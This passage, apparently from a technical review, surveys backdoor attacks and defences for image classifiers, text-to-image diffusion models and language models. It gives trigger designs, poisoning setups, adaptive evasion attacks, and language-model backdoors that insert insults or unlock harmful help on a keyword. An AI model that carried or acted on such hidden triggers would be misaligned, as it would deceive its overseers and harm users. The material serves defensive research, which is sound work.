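An attacker who knows about the shift can compensate by teaching the model that a white square means "automobile" (1), which decodes to "airplane". Wei and colleagues tested adaptive attackers who strengthened their backdoors by using triggers 4 to 10 pixels wide and poisoning rates of 10% to 30%. PDB kept the ASR between 0.2% and 0.8%, and accuracy stayed at about 90% or higher. But these attackers didn't adjust their target, so the low ASR could mean either that the defensive trigger overrode the attacker's trigger, or that it failed to and decoding shifted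 the attacker's target to a different wrong class.

The same problem affects a test in which the attacker moved every label up by two. If the attacker's trigger had overridden the defensive one, decoding would have turned the shift of two into a shift of one, which again doesn't count as a successful attack. The reported ASRs in that test were 2.7% to 4.0%.

There is some direct evidence that the defensive trigger overrides the attacker's. For one attack on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues found that the attacker's trigger changed the network's internal activity much less when the defensive trigger was also present. A better test would report how often triggered images receive their true label, as Liu and colleagues did for NAB. The main results for PDB give only the accuracy on clean images and the ASR. A developer could also replace the shift with a secret random permutation of the labels,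 so that an attacker wouldn't know which target to choose.

The accuracy loss from PDB is also uncertain. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested PDB against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. With PreActResNet-18, average accuracy fell from 93.4% to 91.2%, close to the original result. With ResNet-18, a very similar network, it fell from 94.5% to 81.7%. They don't explain the difference, which may come from the training settings rather than the method. The average ASR was about 1.5% in both cases.

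NAB and PDB both leave the attacker's backdoor in the model. Anyone who copies the weights and runs them without the defensive trigger gets a backdoored classifier. Both defenses are therefore more suitable for a company that runs its own model than for one that publishes it.

### Learning the poison on purpose

Another group of defences exploits how easily models learn backdoors. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) classifies several of them, along with PDB, as proactive defences, which assume a stronger defender than usual because they intervene in training.

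Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), the source of the detector in the comparison above, keeps each example's loss near a threshold early in training. Poisoned examples tend to fall below the threshold because the model learns them faster. ABL records these examples and then trains the model to unlearn them.

Confusion Training goes further and tries to make the model learn only the backdoor. The developer mixes in batches of clean images with random labels, so a cat might be labeled "frog". These batches break the connection between pictures and labels, but they contain no white squares, so the connection between the white square and "airplane" survives. The developer then runs the model on the suspect data. The model still predicts "airplane" for a cat with a white square, which matches its label in the data, but it mostly guesses on clean images, so examples where the prediction matches the label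 are likely to be poisoned.

Many detectors train a model normally and then look for differences between poisoned and clean examples. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) points out that these differences may never appear, or that the attacker may have designed the poison to suppress them. In one of its examples, the poisoned and clean data were much more clearly separated in a standard ResNet18 than in a smaller network. The paper recommends that defenders instead choose a useful difference and train the model to exaggerate it.

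HARVEY also takes this approach. It trains a reference model on the backdoor and uses that model to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones, so that the developer can train the final model on the clean examples.

### A decoy branch for the backdoor

Trapping and Removing (TR), a method by Zhu and colleagues, adds a second branch to the network that runs from the input straight to the final classifier. This branch has only two or three layers, one for each time the main network halves the size of the image. The developer trains both branches together on the poisoned data without separating it, then deletes the small branch, which ideally removes the backdoor too.

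This can work because the white square looks the same in every poisoned image, so a few layers are enough to connect it to "airplane", whereas recognising a cat takes a deeper network. In the first few passes through the data, the small branch had a higher ASR and lower accuracy on clean images than the main one.

Without further measures, however, the main branch eventually learns the backdoor too. The average ASR across five attacks was 91% even after the small branch was deleted. TR therefore adds four losses after the first pass. One makes the two branches represent each image differently, and another makes their predictions differ. A third pushes each branch away from what the other learned in the previous pass, and the fourth keeps the small branch learning in the same direction as before. With all four, the average ASR was 0.5%. Leaving out any one raised it to between 30% and 89%.

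The developer also has to decide how much each branch contributes to the joint prediction. Equal weights kept the ASR at zero in one test but cut accuracy to 82%, because the small branch held on to some easy clean images that the main branch then never learned. Giving the main branch 90% of the weight raised accuracy to 89% but also brought the ASR up to 92%. TR therefore sets the weights separately for each image:

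w_main = E_main / (E_main + E_small)

E is the entropy of a branch's prediction, which is high when the prediction is uncertain. If the small branch recognises an easy cat image with an entropy of 0.1 while the main branch has an entropy of 0.9, the main branch gets 90% of the weight and has to learn to recognise the cat too.

For a cat with a white square, this rule at first also gives more weight to the main branch, since the small branch already predicts "airplane" with high confidence. But the added losses penalise the main branch for making the same prediction. The main branch then predicts some other class with increasing confidence, so the weight shifts back to the small branch, whose "airplane" prediction matches the label in the data.

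As a result, the main branch may learn to give triggered images a wrong label other than the attacker's target. In one case that Zhu and colleagues examine in detail, it gave nearly all the probability to a class that was neither the target nor the true one. The test counts this as a successful defence, as it does when PDB decodes an airplane into a truck.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, TR reduced the average ASR across ten attacks from 94.5% to 0.4%, while accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. TR needs no clean images. In a timing test with a smaller network, TR took 1,332 seconds, compared with 1,052 for ordinary training and 3,360 for PDB.

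TR is sensitive to the size of the small branch, at least for harder attacks:

| Attack | ASR, one layer block | ASR, two blocks (standard) | ASR, three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a fixed patch) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WaNet (a slight warp) | 81.7% | 1.3% | 80.4% |
| Dynamic (a different trigger for each image) | 86.3% | 1.1% | 65.2% |

A branch that is too small can't learn a complicated trigger, while one that is too large makes such confident predictions that the weighting rule keeps sending the poisoned images to the main branch. Zhu and colleagues suggest starting from the standard size and adjusting it when new attacks appear. But a developer without the attacker's trigger can't measure the ASR, so they couldn't tell that the size needed adjusting.

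### Three attacks designed against the decoy

Zhu and colleagues also tested TR against attackers who know how it works. These attackers train their own model and use it to optimise an almost invisible trigger for each poisoned image, changing no colour value by more than 8 out of 255. They then release the images and have no further influence on training.

| What the attacker tries to do | Before the defence: accuracy / ASR | With TR: accuracy / ASR |
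|---|---|---|
| Make poisoned images slow to learn | 88.2% / 99.99% | 94.5% / 0% |
| Stop the small branch from learning them | 81.0% / 99.8% | 94.2% / 0.01% |
| Make their features resemble those of clean images | 75.6% / 80.8% | 90.0% / 1.9% |

All three attacks failed, but the table doesn't show that TR stopped them. The figures before the defence appear to come from the attacker's own model, which trained for only 10 passes. This would explain why accuracy rose so much with TR. Zhu and colleagues attribute the low ASRs to the triggers, which they say work poorly when another model trains on them from scratch. If so, the attacks might also have failed against a developer who used no defence. Zhu and colleagues could have checked this by training an ordinary model on the same images, but they report no such test.

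The second attack provides some evidence for TR. The small branch again learned the poisoned images first, so those images must still have contained something that a new model could learn. All three tests used CIFAR-10. The study does not cover attacks in which the attacker also controls training, and Zhu and colleagues leave extending TR to such attacks for future work.

### Why the override does not carry over to image generation

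No one appears to have published a defence of this kind for an unconditional diffusion model, which generates images from noise without a label or prompt. The most similar defences put a defensive trigger into a text encoder or a language model. Wei and colleagues leave applying PDB to other machine-learning tasks for future work.

Part of the reason is that NAB and PDB protect a developer who trains on someone else's data, while BadDiffusion and similar attacks require the attacker to control the noising process. A developer who runs an ordinary training program therefore has no backdoor of this type to override. Someone who downloads a finished model could still fine-tune it to add a defensive backdoor, but would need a different design from NAB's or PDB's.

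NAB can't directly protect an unconditional model because it replaces wrong labels with better ones, and an unconditional model has no labels. PDB can change the label "cat" to "deer" because the developer can reverse the change, but a model that starts from pure noise has no single correct image to recover, since any good image is acceptable. If the defender trained the model to produce ordinary images whenever the noise contains the defensive trigger, the model could do so by ignoring the trigger. PDB's shifted labels avoid this problem.

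A closer equivalent would be to train the model to generate colour negatives when the defensive trigger is present, which the defender would then invert. If the attacker's trigger overrode the defensive one, the defender would end up with a negative of the target. The attack would count as a failure, even though the image would be useless.

Even then, the defensive trigger would have to keep overriding the attacker's trigger throughout denoising, whereas a classifier produces its output in one pass. PDB would also lose its protection against copying, because starting noise has no fixed range and about 2% of its values are above 2. An attacker who can submit noise can therefore also submit the defensive trigger.

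A defensive trigger would often add little, because a company that draws the starting noise itself can keep the attacker's trigger out without one. It would be useful mainly where outsiders supply the noise.

### When a diffusion model trains on poisoned images

Altered training images can still affect a diffusion model that learns from captions or class labels. *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (Pan et al., 2023) studied an attacker who adds a trigger to some training images and mislabels them, without changing the noising process. The trigger is then part of the images the model learns to generate. The trained model produced some images that didn't match the prompt. The trigger also appeared in a larger share of generated images than of training images, which the paper calls trigger amplification.

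The effect can help a defender find the poison. If 5% of the training images have a white square but 15% of the generated ones do, a detector that looks for unusual repeated patterns has three times as many examples in a sample of the same size. Once the defender knows the pattern, they can search the original data for it. The diffusion model learns the poison and makes it easier to detect, much as Confusion Training does with a classifier. The method doesn't require a defensive trigger and doesn't clean the diffusion model.

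Pan and colleagues also found that, at low poisoning rates, a classifier trained on the diffusion model's images was less vulnerable to the backdoor than one trained on the poisoned originals. This can happen even though the trigger appears more often in the generated images, because the attack depends on pairing the trigger with a wrong label. If the prompt is "cat" and the model generates a cat with a white square, the image has the trigger but the right label, so it teaches the classifier that a white square doesn't always mean "airplane".

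## What changes when the trigger is in the text prompt?

Users of image generators normally type a prompt and let the software generate the starting noise. An attacker who wants ordinary users to activate a backdoor therefore has good reason to hide the trigger in the text. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a single odd character, as in "a phôto of a dog", an example from the detection paper *BlackMirror* (2026). Elijah, TERD and PureDiffusion all examine the starting noise, which is normal in this case.

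### How words reach the picture

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion first passes the prompt through a text encoder, often the one from CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding.

The U-Net, which does the denoising, reads these embeddings through its cross-attention layers. At each position in the image, a layer computes a query q from the image so far and compares it with a key k_i for each token:

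M_i = exp(q · k_i / sqrt(d)) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / sqrt(d))

Here d is the dimension of the vectors, and the weights M_i at one position add up to 1. The layer mixes information from the tokens in these proportions. The weights for one token across all positions form its attention map, which shows where the token affects the picture. For "a dog on a beach", the map for "dog" should be strongest where the dog appears.

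An attacker can plant a backdoor with a text trigger in either the text encoder or the U-Net. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) alter only the text encoder, which takes less than two minutes per backdoor. When a prompt contains a Cyrillic "о" in place of the Latin one, the encoder returns an embedding close to that of a prompt the attacker chose, and the unmodified U-Net generates the image from that embedding.

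BadT2I and EvilEdit do not change the text encoder. BadT2I trains the U-Net on poisoned data, so that an invisible space character or the sentence "I like this photo." adds a patch to the image. EvilEdit directly edits the matrices in the cross-attention layers. In one model that Wang and colleagues used to test Backdoor Sentinel, "beautiful dog" produces a zebra. Other attacks use a LoRA, a small file of extra weights that people download to customise a model.

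Mo and colleagues suggest two remedies for text triggers, a clean encoder and human inspection, but these don't cover every case. A fresh copy of CLIP removes a Rickrolling backdoor, which is in the text encoder. It doesn't help against BadT2I, which leaves the encoder clean, and an inspector can't see BadT2I's invisible-space trigger. Software can strip out unusual characters, but this wouldn't catch a trigger made of ordinary words, such as "beautiful dog".

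### Why a search of the noise finds nothing

An attacker who uses a text trigger never trains the model on shifted noise, so no noise pattern leads to the target. Whatever Elijah's search returns is therefore unrelated to the backdoor.

Searching for a trigger in the prompt is much harder than searching for one in the noise, because a program can't change one word gradually into another the way it can adjust a noise pattern. CLIP has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens. At 14 seconds per image, a typical time for an RTX 3080 graphics card, trying each token once would take eight days, and trying every pair would take more than a thousand years.

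A defender could optimise an embedding instead of a word, since embeddings are continuous. Recognising a trigger once the search has found it is harder. An input pattern that always produces the same picture is suspicious in an unconditional model, but words in a text-to-image model are supposed to do this, and "Eiffel Tower" produces much the same picture every time. The defender needs a way to tell a trigger from an ordinary word with a strong meaning.

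### T2IShield: finding the trigger through attention

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, found a possible sign of a trigger in the attention maps. In an ordinary prompt, each word has a distinct map. When the prompt contains a trigger, the other words' maps come to resemble the trigger's. They call this the "Assimilation Phenomenon" and attribute it to the trigger having to suppress the other words to produce its target.

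Their simpler test measures how much the maps differ:

F = (1/L) Σ_i ||M^(i) − M̄||

L is the number of tokens, M^(i) is the map for token i averaged over 50 denoising steps, and M̄ is the average of all the maps. Suppose a picture has two positions and the prompt has two words, with maps (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The average map is (0.5, 0.5), and each word's map is 0.57 away from it, so F is 0.57. If a trigger makes both maps (0.5, 0.5), F is zero. On real maps, the test flags any prompt with an F below 2.5.

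The second test measures how the maps vary together. It reduces each map to 20 numbers, computes their covariance matrix and passes it to a linear classifier. Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on 3,000 clean prompts and 3,000 triggered ones, then evaluated both tests on the same number of new prompts with different triggers and targets. In the table, precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger, recall is the share of triggered prompts that the test flags, and F1 combines the two.

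| Attack | Distance test: precision / recall / F1 | Covariance test: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling (text encoder) | 92.5% / 97.8% / 95.0% | 96.6% / 85.8% / 90.8% |
| VillanDiffusion (LoRA on the U-Net) | 66.1% / 95.8% / 78.0% | 80.2% / 95.0% / 86.9% |

On a test set in which half the prompts contained a trigger, the average F1 was 86.5% for the distance test and 88.9% for the covariance test. On the VillanDiffusion part, the covariance test had a precision of 80.2% and a recall of 95%. If half the prompts in that part also contained a trigger, the test flagged about 23% of the clean ones. At that rate, with one triggered prompt in a thousand, it would flag more than 200 clean prompts for every triggered one.

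The covariance test also needs to be trained on the right kind of attack. When Wang and colleagues trained it only on VillanDiffusion, its recall on Rickrolling fell to 67.6%. The distance test transferred better in this direction, with an F1 of 94.7%.

Both tests take a few hundredths of a second or less, so a slower second stage can filter out the false alarms. This stage looks for the trigger by repeatedly cutting the prompt in half. Suppose "latte" makes the model draw a hacker, as in one of *BlackMirror*'s test models, and the prompt is "a cup of latte on a wooden table". The second stage generates an image from "a cup of latte" and compares it with the image from the full prompt. Both show a hacker, so it keeps this half and repeats the process until only "latte" remains. If neither half reproduces the original image, it treats the prompt as a false alarm.

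With a CLIP similarity threshold of 0.85, this search had an F1 of 0.86 on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts. It took an average of 39 seconds per prompt, about as long as generating three images.

The search works only if one half always contains the whole trigger. If the cut falls between "beautiful" and "dog", neither half activates the backdoor, and the program wrongly clears the prompt. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that T2IShield identified every token of the trigger in 86.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger, 81.3% with a trigger of several tokens and 73.8% with a whole-sentence trigger.

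### Making the trigger mean nothing

Once the defender knows the trigger, T2IShield edits the model so that the word behaves like an empty prompt. Wang and colleagues did this with two existing methods for changing what a model associates with a word. Refact edits the text encoder, while UCE edits the cross-attention weights. They tried both on 16 triggers, with 100 prompts for each:

| | No repair | UCE | Refact |
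|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 97% | 20% | 1% |
| Similarity to the image without the trigger | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The ASR alone overstates how well UCE works. UCE brought the ASR to zero for all eight Rickrolling triggers, but the images were still nothing like the ones the prompts should have produced. The ASR stayed at 100% for three VillanDiffusion triggers, "coffee", "kitty" and "mignneko". Wang and colleagues think meaningless tokens are easier to edit in the text encoder than in cross-attention.

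Refact also worked against VillanDiffusion, although that backdoor is in the U-Net. The edited encoder presumably no longer passes on the embedding that the U-Net responds to, so the backdoor is still there but the trigger word doesn't activate it. Combining the repaired model's U-Net with a fresh copy of CLIP would probably reactivate the backdoor. Users do swap these parts, so this is a weaker form of removal than changing the U-Net.

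The edit also deletes the word's ordinary meaning. This doesn't matter for "mignneko", which has none, but a user who asks for a cup of coffee may get an image without any. The similarity score can't detect this loss, because it compares the repaired model's image with one from a prompt that leaves out the trigger. For ordinary words, the defender would do better to restore the normal meaning.

### Overwriting a person's name

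In *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023) use the Rickrolling attack to make CLIP forget people by replacing one meaning with another. The team includes all three inventors of the attack, who had suggested in 2022 that it could also make an encoder forget phrases related to nudity or violence. The link they want to remove, between a person's name and face, comes from photographs and captions that CLIP's developers collected from the web, not from an attacker tampering with the model.

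The defender plants a backdoor whose trigger is the person's name and whose target is a neutral word such as "human". This requires two copies of the text encoder: a teacher M, which stays frozen, and a student M̃, which learns the new behaviour. The student minimises

L = −mean_T cos(M(x), M̃(x)) − α · mean_Z cos(M(x′), M̃(x)) + β ||θ̃ − θ||

T is a set of ordinary captions, and Z is a set of captions that contain the name. For each caption x in Z, x′ is the same caption with the neutral word in place of the name. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The first term keeps the student's response to ordinary captions unchanged. The second makes the student treat the name as the neutral word, and the third keeps its weights θ̃ close to the original weights θ. For the smaller of the two encoders tested, α was 0.6 and β was 0.01.

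To make a training example, the program replaces a random word in a caption with the name. "A boat on a lake" becomes "A boat Joe Biden a lake", and the student learns to give this caption the same embedding that the teacher gives "A boat human a lake". The captions make no sense, but training on them teaches the student to treat the name as "human" wherever it appears.

The first two terms closely resemble those in Elijah's repair. The training differs mainly in what the trigger is, even though Hintersdorf and colleagues plant a backdoor whereas An and colleagues remove one.

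To test whether CLIP had forgotten someone, the researchers showed it photographs of the person and 1,000 possible names. They chose only people whom CLIP could already identify, so this privacy attack had a 100% success rate before the training. Afterward it failed every time, even when they removed 64 names at once. Prompts with a name now had almost the same embeddings as prompts with "human" (a similarity above 0.99), while the embeddings of ordinary captions barely changed. Using "person", "actor", "adult" or even "child" as the neutral word instead of "human" made no difference.

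The side effects were small. Removing 64 names lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, by 0.05 percentage points with the penalty on weight changes and by 0.68 without it. The paper's text labels both figures as results without the penalty, which is evidently a mistake. The training took a few minutes and didn't need CLIP's original data.

Hintersdorf and colleagues also put the altered encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated five images each for "a portrait of" Joe Biden, Adam Sandler and Arnold Schwarzenegger. They judged the images by eye and found that the faces were no longer recognisable, while the pose and background mostly stayed similar.

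Removing faces from CLIP's image encoder was much harder. It worked reliably for one or two people but less well as the number grew. Removing 64 faces cut the encoder's accuracy at naming people in a set of celebrity photographs from 54% to 0.2%, so it had apparently lost the ability to recognise faces in general. The embeddings of different faces are closer together than those of captions with different names, so it is difficult to move one without moving its neighbours. Removing a text trigger close in meaning to ordinary words could cause similar damage.

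These results show that a defender who knows the exact phrase can overwrite a link in a text encoder quickly and at little cost. They don't show that the method defeats an attacker, who would have trained the unwanted link deliberately and kept the phrase secret. A defender could probably still use the same loss against Rickrolling, by putting captions with the Cyrillic "о" in Z and using the same captions with a Latin "o" as the targets. The frozen teacher would also have the backdoor, but it would receive only clean text. Refact's results with Rickrolling triggers suggest that this would work, although Hintersdorf and colleagues didn't try it.

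They expect the method to miss other ways of referring to the same person. After it removes "Arnold Schwarzenegger", the prompt "Terminator" may still produce his face, because the training changes the response to one name and the model can still draw him. They suggest that future work could remap a whole region of embeddings around the name.

### Using the poisoned model as its own teacher

If the backdoor is in the U-Net, the defender can train the U-Net in a similar way. *Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) uses the backdoored model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives, for example, "starry night sky", and the student receives the same prompt with the trigger added. The student learns to predict the same noise as the teacher, and so to ignore the trigger. The defender doesn't need a clean model or the original training data, but does have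 to know the trigger.

Their full method also compares attention maps:

L = (1−α) L_pred + α L_attn

L_pred is the mean squared difference between the two noise predictions, and L_attn is the same measure for the attention maps. The best α was 0.5. The teacher's prompt doesn't contain the trigger, so the teacher has no attention map for it and the defender has to make up a target. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried three targets: random noise, which scatters the trigger's attention over the picture; a black image, which suppresses that attention; and the map of a random word.

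They tested two BadT2I backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4. One adds a patch to the corner of the image and the other turns the image black and white. People looked at images from 100 triggered prompts and counted how many were clean:

| Repair | Patch backdoor | Black-and-white backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on triggered prompts with the correct images | 97% | 81% |
| Concept erasure | 20% | 59% |
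| Distillation without attention maps | 97% | 90% |
| With the trigger's map matched to noise | 100% | 85% |
| With the trigger's map matched to a black image | 98% | 93% |
| With the trigger's map matched to a random word's | 45% | 76% |

The abstract reports 100% for patches and 93% for styles, but these figures come from different versions of the method. A defender limited to one version would probably choose the black image, with 98% and 93%. Plain distillation reached 97% and 90%, and these gaps of one and three images out of 100 could easily be due to chance. The attention maps may be more useful for preserving the rest of the picture. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues report that plain distillation removed the patch but changed the image considerably, though they show this only with examples. Attention maps on their own, with α at 1, removed nothing.

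The defender may not need the whole trigger. For a model with the trigger "New Trigger", training on "New" alone removed the patch from 99% of images, and training on "Trigger" alone removed it from 95%. This resembles the finding that Elijah can remove a backdoor with an inexact τ, but the evidence comes from only one trigger phrase. Training the model to behave as though "New" were absent could also make it ignore the word in "a new car". The quality score wouldn't detect this because it rates only how good an image looks.

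Much the same team (Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues) had earlier proposed a defense in *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (2025). It finds the parts of the image that the trigger affects and blends in content from a clean version. They report removing the patch every time. But as they describe it, the method needs the intermediate image for the same prompt without the trigger, and a defender who has that could finish generating the clean image instead.

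Anyone who knows the trigger can delete it from incoming prompts. A company that runs its own image generator may need only a filter that does this. Changing the weights matters more when other people will download the model, since they may not use the filter. Hintersdorf and colleagues also avoid filters because a published list of names to block would reveal whose information the model contains.

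A defender who doesn't know the trigger can alter every prompt. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that simple changes to the text were effective against the leading attacks, with little loss of image quality. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the prompt more heavily, because a backdoor can also affect tokens close to the trigger in the embedding space. Both methods work without the model's weights, but they leave the backdoor in place.

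### Newer models and looser triggers

T2IShield, *Sealing The Backdoor* and Spatial Attention Unlearning repaired only Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Backdoor Sentinel also repaired the larger SDXL. Li and colleagues tested detection and trigger location on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but not removal.

The NDDL method learns how image generation normally proceeds. At each denoising step, it summarises the attention maps, the partly finished image and the predicted noise. A small network, trained only on clean prompts, predicts the next summary from the current one. NDDL flags a prompt if the prediction error is unusually large over any short run of steps. To locate the trigger, it replaces each word in turn with words such as "the" or "with" and checks whether the error falls.

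On Stable Diffusion 1.5, NDDL classified between 96.8% and 99% of prompts correctly across five attacks, compared with 73.3% to 85.5% for T2IShield. On SDXL, its accuracy was above 97% for every attack. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, its accuracy was 91.2% against Rickrolling, and it found the exact trigger 87.5% of the time. Attention alone was unreliable in these tests. Against BadT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.5, NDDL's accuracy was 63.5% with only the attention summaries, compared with 99% with all three kinds of summary.

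Removal by remapping may also be more complicated in newer models. Stable Diffusion 3, for example, has three text encoders. If an attacker has altered more than one, remapping the trigger in only one may leave it working through the others. According to *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), researchers had hardly studied backdoors in such models.

The trigger can also be a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that activates on differently worded prompts with the same meaning. If a defender remapped one wording, the others would still work, much as removing "Arnold Schwarzenegger" may leave "Terminator" working.

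## Does the approach work for language models?

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the prompt and everything it has written so far. An attacker who controls the first words of a response can therefore steer the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, built a simple example with the trigger "Current year 2023". Without the trigger, the model answers a question about snow and rain correctly. With the trigger in front of the question, it writes "You are stupid." and then gives the same correct answer.

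Other backdoors can make a model help with harmful requests. One version of Llama 2 refuses to help with hacking unless the request includes the word "CalatheaOrnata". Ordinary safety training may not remove these backdoors. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that backdoors survived both further fine-tuning and training on human preferences.

Defensive backdoors for classifiers don't transfer easily to language models. PDB trains the model to answer with the next class and then reverses the shift, but a paragraph has no next class. Treating each possible response as a class would be impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. A defender could choose a reversible code, such as writing every answer backwards, but the model would have to learn to write well in that code. Non-Adversarial Backdoor has a similar problem because it replaces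 suspicious labels with better guesses, and an open-ended question can have many good answers.

Some researchers try to remove the backdoor from the weights, while others leave the unwanted behaviour in the model and use text in the prompt to control when it appears.

### SANDE: training a stand-in for the trigger

Li and colleagues' method, SANDE, resembles Elijah's repair of diffusion models. The defender finds something that acts like the trigger, then trains the model to respond to it normally. The defender doesn't need to know the actual trigger, but does need the model's weights, some clean examples, and at least the start of the malicious response.

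If the defender knew the trigger, they could simply add it to clean prompts and train the model to give the clean answers. Li and colleagues call this overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT). The usual way to make a model forget something is to lower the probability of the whole unwanted response. In the weather example, this would also discourage the correct answer that follows the insult, whereas OSFT removes only the insult.

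When the trigger is unknown, SANDE first trains a "parrot prompt", a short series of embeddings placed before the user's text. With r for the malicious response, p for the parrot prompt and x for a clean prompt, the program freezes the model and adjusts p to minimise

−Σ log Pr(r | p, x)

It then freezes p and trains the model to give the clean answer y by minimising

−Σ log Pr(y | p, x)

Using embeddings avoids the difficulty of searching through words, and knowing r tells the defender what the search should produce.

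Li and colleagues tested four models, made by training Llama2-7b and Qwen1.5-4b on each of two instruction datasets with 5% of the examples poisoned. They used 10,000 examples for the repair. The table gives the range of ASRs across the four models and the average change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Repair | What the defender knows about the attack | ASR | Change in MMLU, points |
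|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.97% to 100% | – |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | nothing | 94.9% to 99.9% | +0.5 |
| OSFT | the trigger | 0% to 0.02% | 0.0 |
| SANDE | the malicious response | 0% to 0.34% | −1.6 |
| SANDE-P | the first token of that response | 0% to 0.13% | −3.1 |

SANDE removes backdoors almost as well as OSFT but harms the model's performance more. SANDE-P lowered one model's score on a harder science test by 6.8 points. Fine-mixing, an older method that blends the model's weights with those of a clean model, also brought the ASR to zero and lowered the MMLU score by about 2 points. SANDE has the advantage of not needing a clean model.

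Clean fine-tuning did better with examples from a different dataset. It cut the ASR to 5.7% and 1.2% on the two Llama models but left it at about 99% on the Qwen models, so a defender couldn't rely on it.

It's less clear that the parrot prompt finds the backdoor. Trained embeddings might make even a clean model begin with "You are stupid". If so, the second stage may simply teach the model never to open with that phrase. This could explain why the first token was enough. A model that learns not to start with "You" can't start with "You are stupid", but it also loses some good answers, which would fit SANDE-P's larger drop in performance. Running the same procedure on a clean model would show whether the parrot prompt depends on the backdoor.

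Li and colleagues assume that the malicious text always comes at the start of the response. SANDE also worked when the model chose at random among several insults, and with four other pairs of triggers and responses, where the attack success rate was at most 1.35%. But these were all short, recognisable phrases. If the trigger made a model write subtly insecure code, the defender might have no opening words to train on.

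### Backdoor Collapse: making the triggers share a pathway

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the defender knows neither the attacker's trigger nor the response it produces. Its method, Locphylax, needs the model's weights and clean training examples. It plants two new backdoors, then trains the model to respond normally to their triggers. This is meant to remove the attacker's backdoor as well.

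In the main example, the attacker's trigger is "Current year 2024", which makes the model begin its answers with "Aha". The defender then trains the model to respond to two other triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", with "What can I say". After this training, the attacker's trigger also tends to produce "What can I say", although that trigger never appeared in the new data. The model seems to have learned a general rule that odd phrases call for this response.

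Lin and colleagues found that the new response didn't fully replace the attacker's, so they added a clustering loss. For each prompt that contains one of the defender's triggers, the program takes the final layer's hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model predicts the next token. The loss penalises its squared distance from the average state for that trigger and from the average for the other trigger. The full loss is

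L = L_inj + α L_cluster

where L_inj trains the model on clean examples and on both planted backdoors. The weight α brings the two losses to the same order of magnitude. If they start at 2 and 400, for example, α is 0.01.

In the second stage, the defender pairs prompts containing the planted triggers with the correct answers. The defender can't include the attacker's trigger, so the repair has to spread to it through whatever the three triggers share.

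Lin and colleagues support this explanation with plots showing the three triggers' hidden states close together in the final layer. This is weak evidence, because prompts that lead to the same next word should have similar final states. A more convincing test involved attention heads, the parts of each layer that pass information between tokens. In a Qwen model, disabling single heads in the layers most important to the attacker's backdoor cut its ASR by an average of 40%. After the defender planted the new triggers, the most important layer moved from layer 18 to layer 4. The new backdoors also depended on single heads in layer 4, and disabling one of these heads cut the attacker's ASR by an average of 94%. The attacker's trigger had apparently started to use the same pathway as the defender's.

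The main test used sentiment classification, with a word, a phrase or a passage of Shakespeare as the trigger. The average ASRs were:

| Model | No repair | Clean fine-tuning | PDB | Locphylax | Change in task accuracy with Locphylax, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 39.9% | 5.9% | +1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.3% | 90.3% | 18.1% | 2.9% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 39.0% | 4.4% | +0.1 |

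The average MMLU score also rose by 0.5 points. Locphylax reduced the attack success rate to 8.25% or less against backdoors planted by editing the weights directly or corrupting the human feedback used in training.

Lin and colleagues also tried a backdoor in which the model first refuses a harmful request and then fulfils it. Locphylax reduced the ASR from 96% to zero on Mistral and from 100% to zero on Qwen. This test used only 26 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 13%. Two of the older methods also reduced the ASR to zero on Qwen.

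Locphylax was weaker when the trigger was a sentence structure, such as opening a request with an adverb, rather than a particular phrase. On Llama-3-8B, 23% of the triggered requests still succeeded. If the method works by teaching the model one rule for all odd phrases, it would likely miss this kind of trigger, because the sentence contains no odd phrase.

Neither SANDE's nor Locphylax's main tests include a search for new triggers after the repair, so, as with Elijah, another trigger might still work.

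### P2P: a harmless trigger on every prompt

*P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts PDB for a developer who fine-tunes a language model on data that may be poisoned. The developer doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger or target, or which examples are poisoned. They add a short prompt to some of the examples as a harmless trigger and change the answers to those examples. After training, they put the same prompt in front of every input.

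For classification with n classes, P2P changes label i to i + n. If 0 means a negative review and 1 a positive one, the new labels are 2 and 3, which the developer reads as negative and positive. For open-ended tasks, P2P adds a fixed prefix to the original answer.

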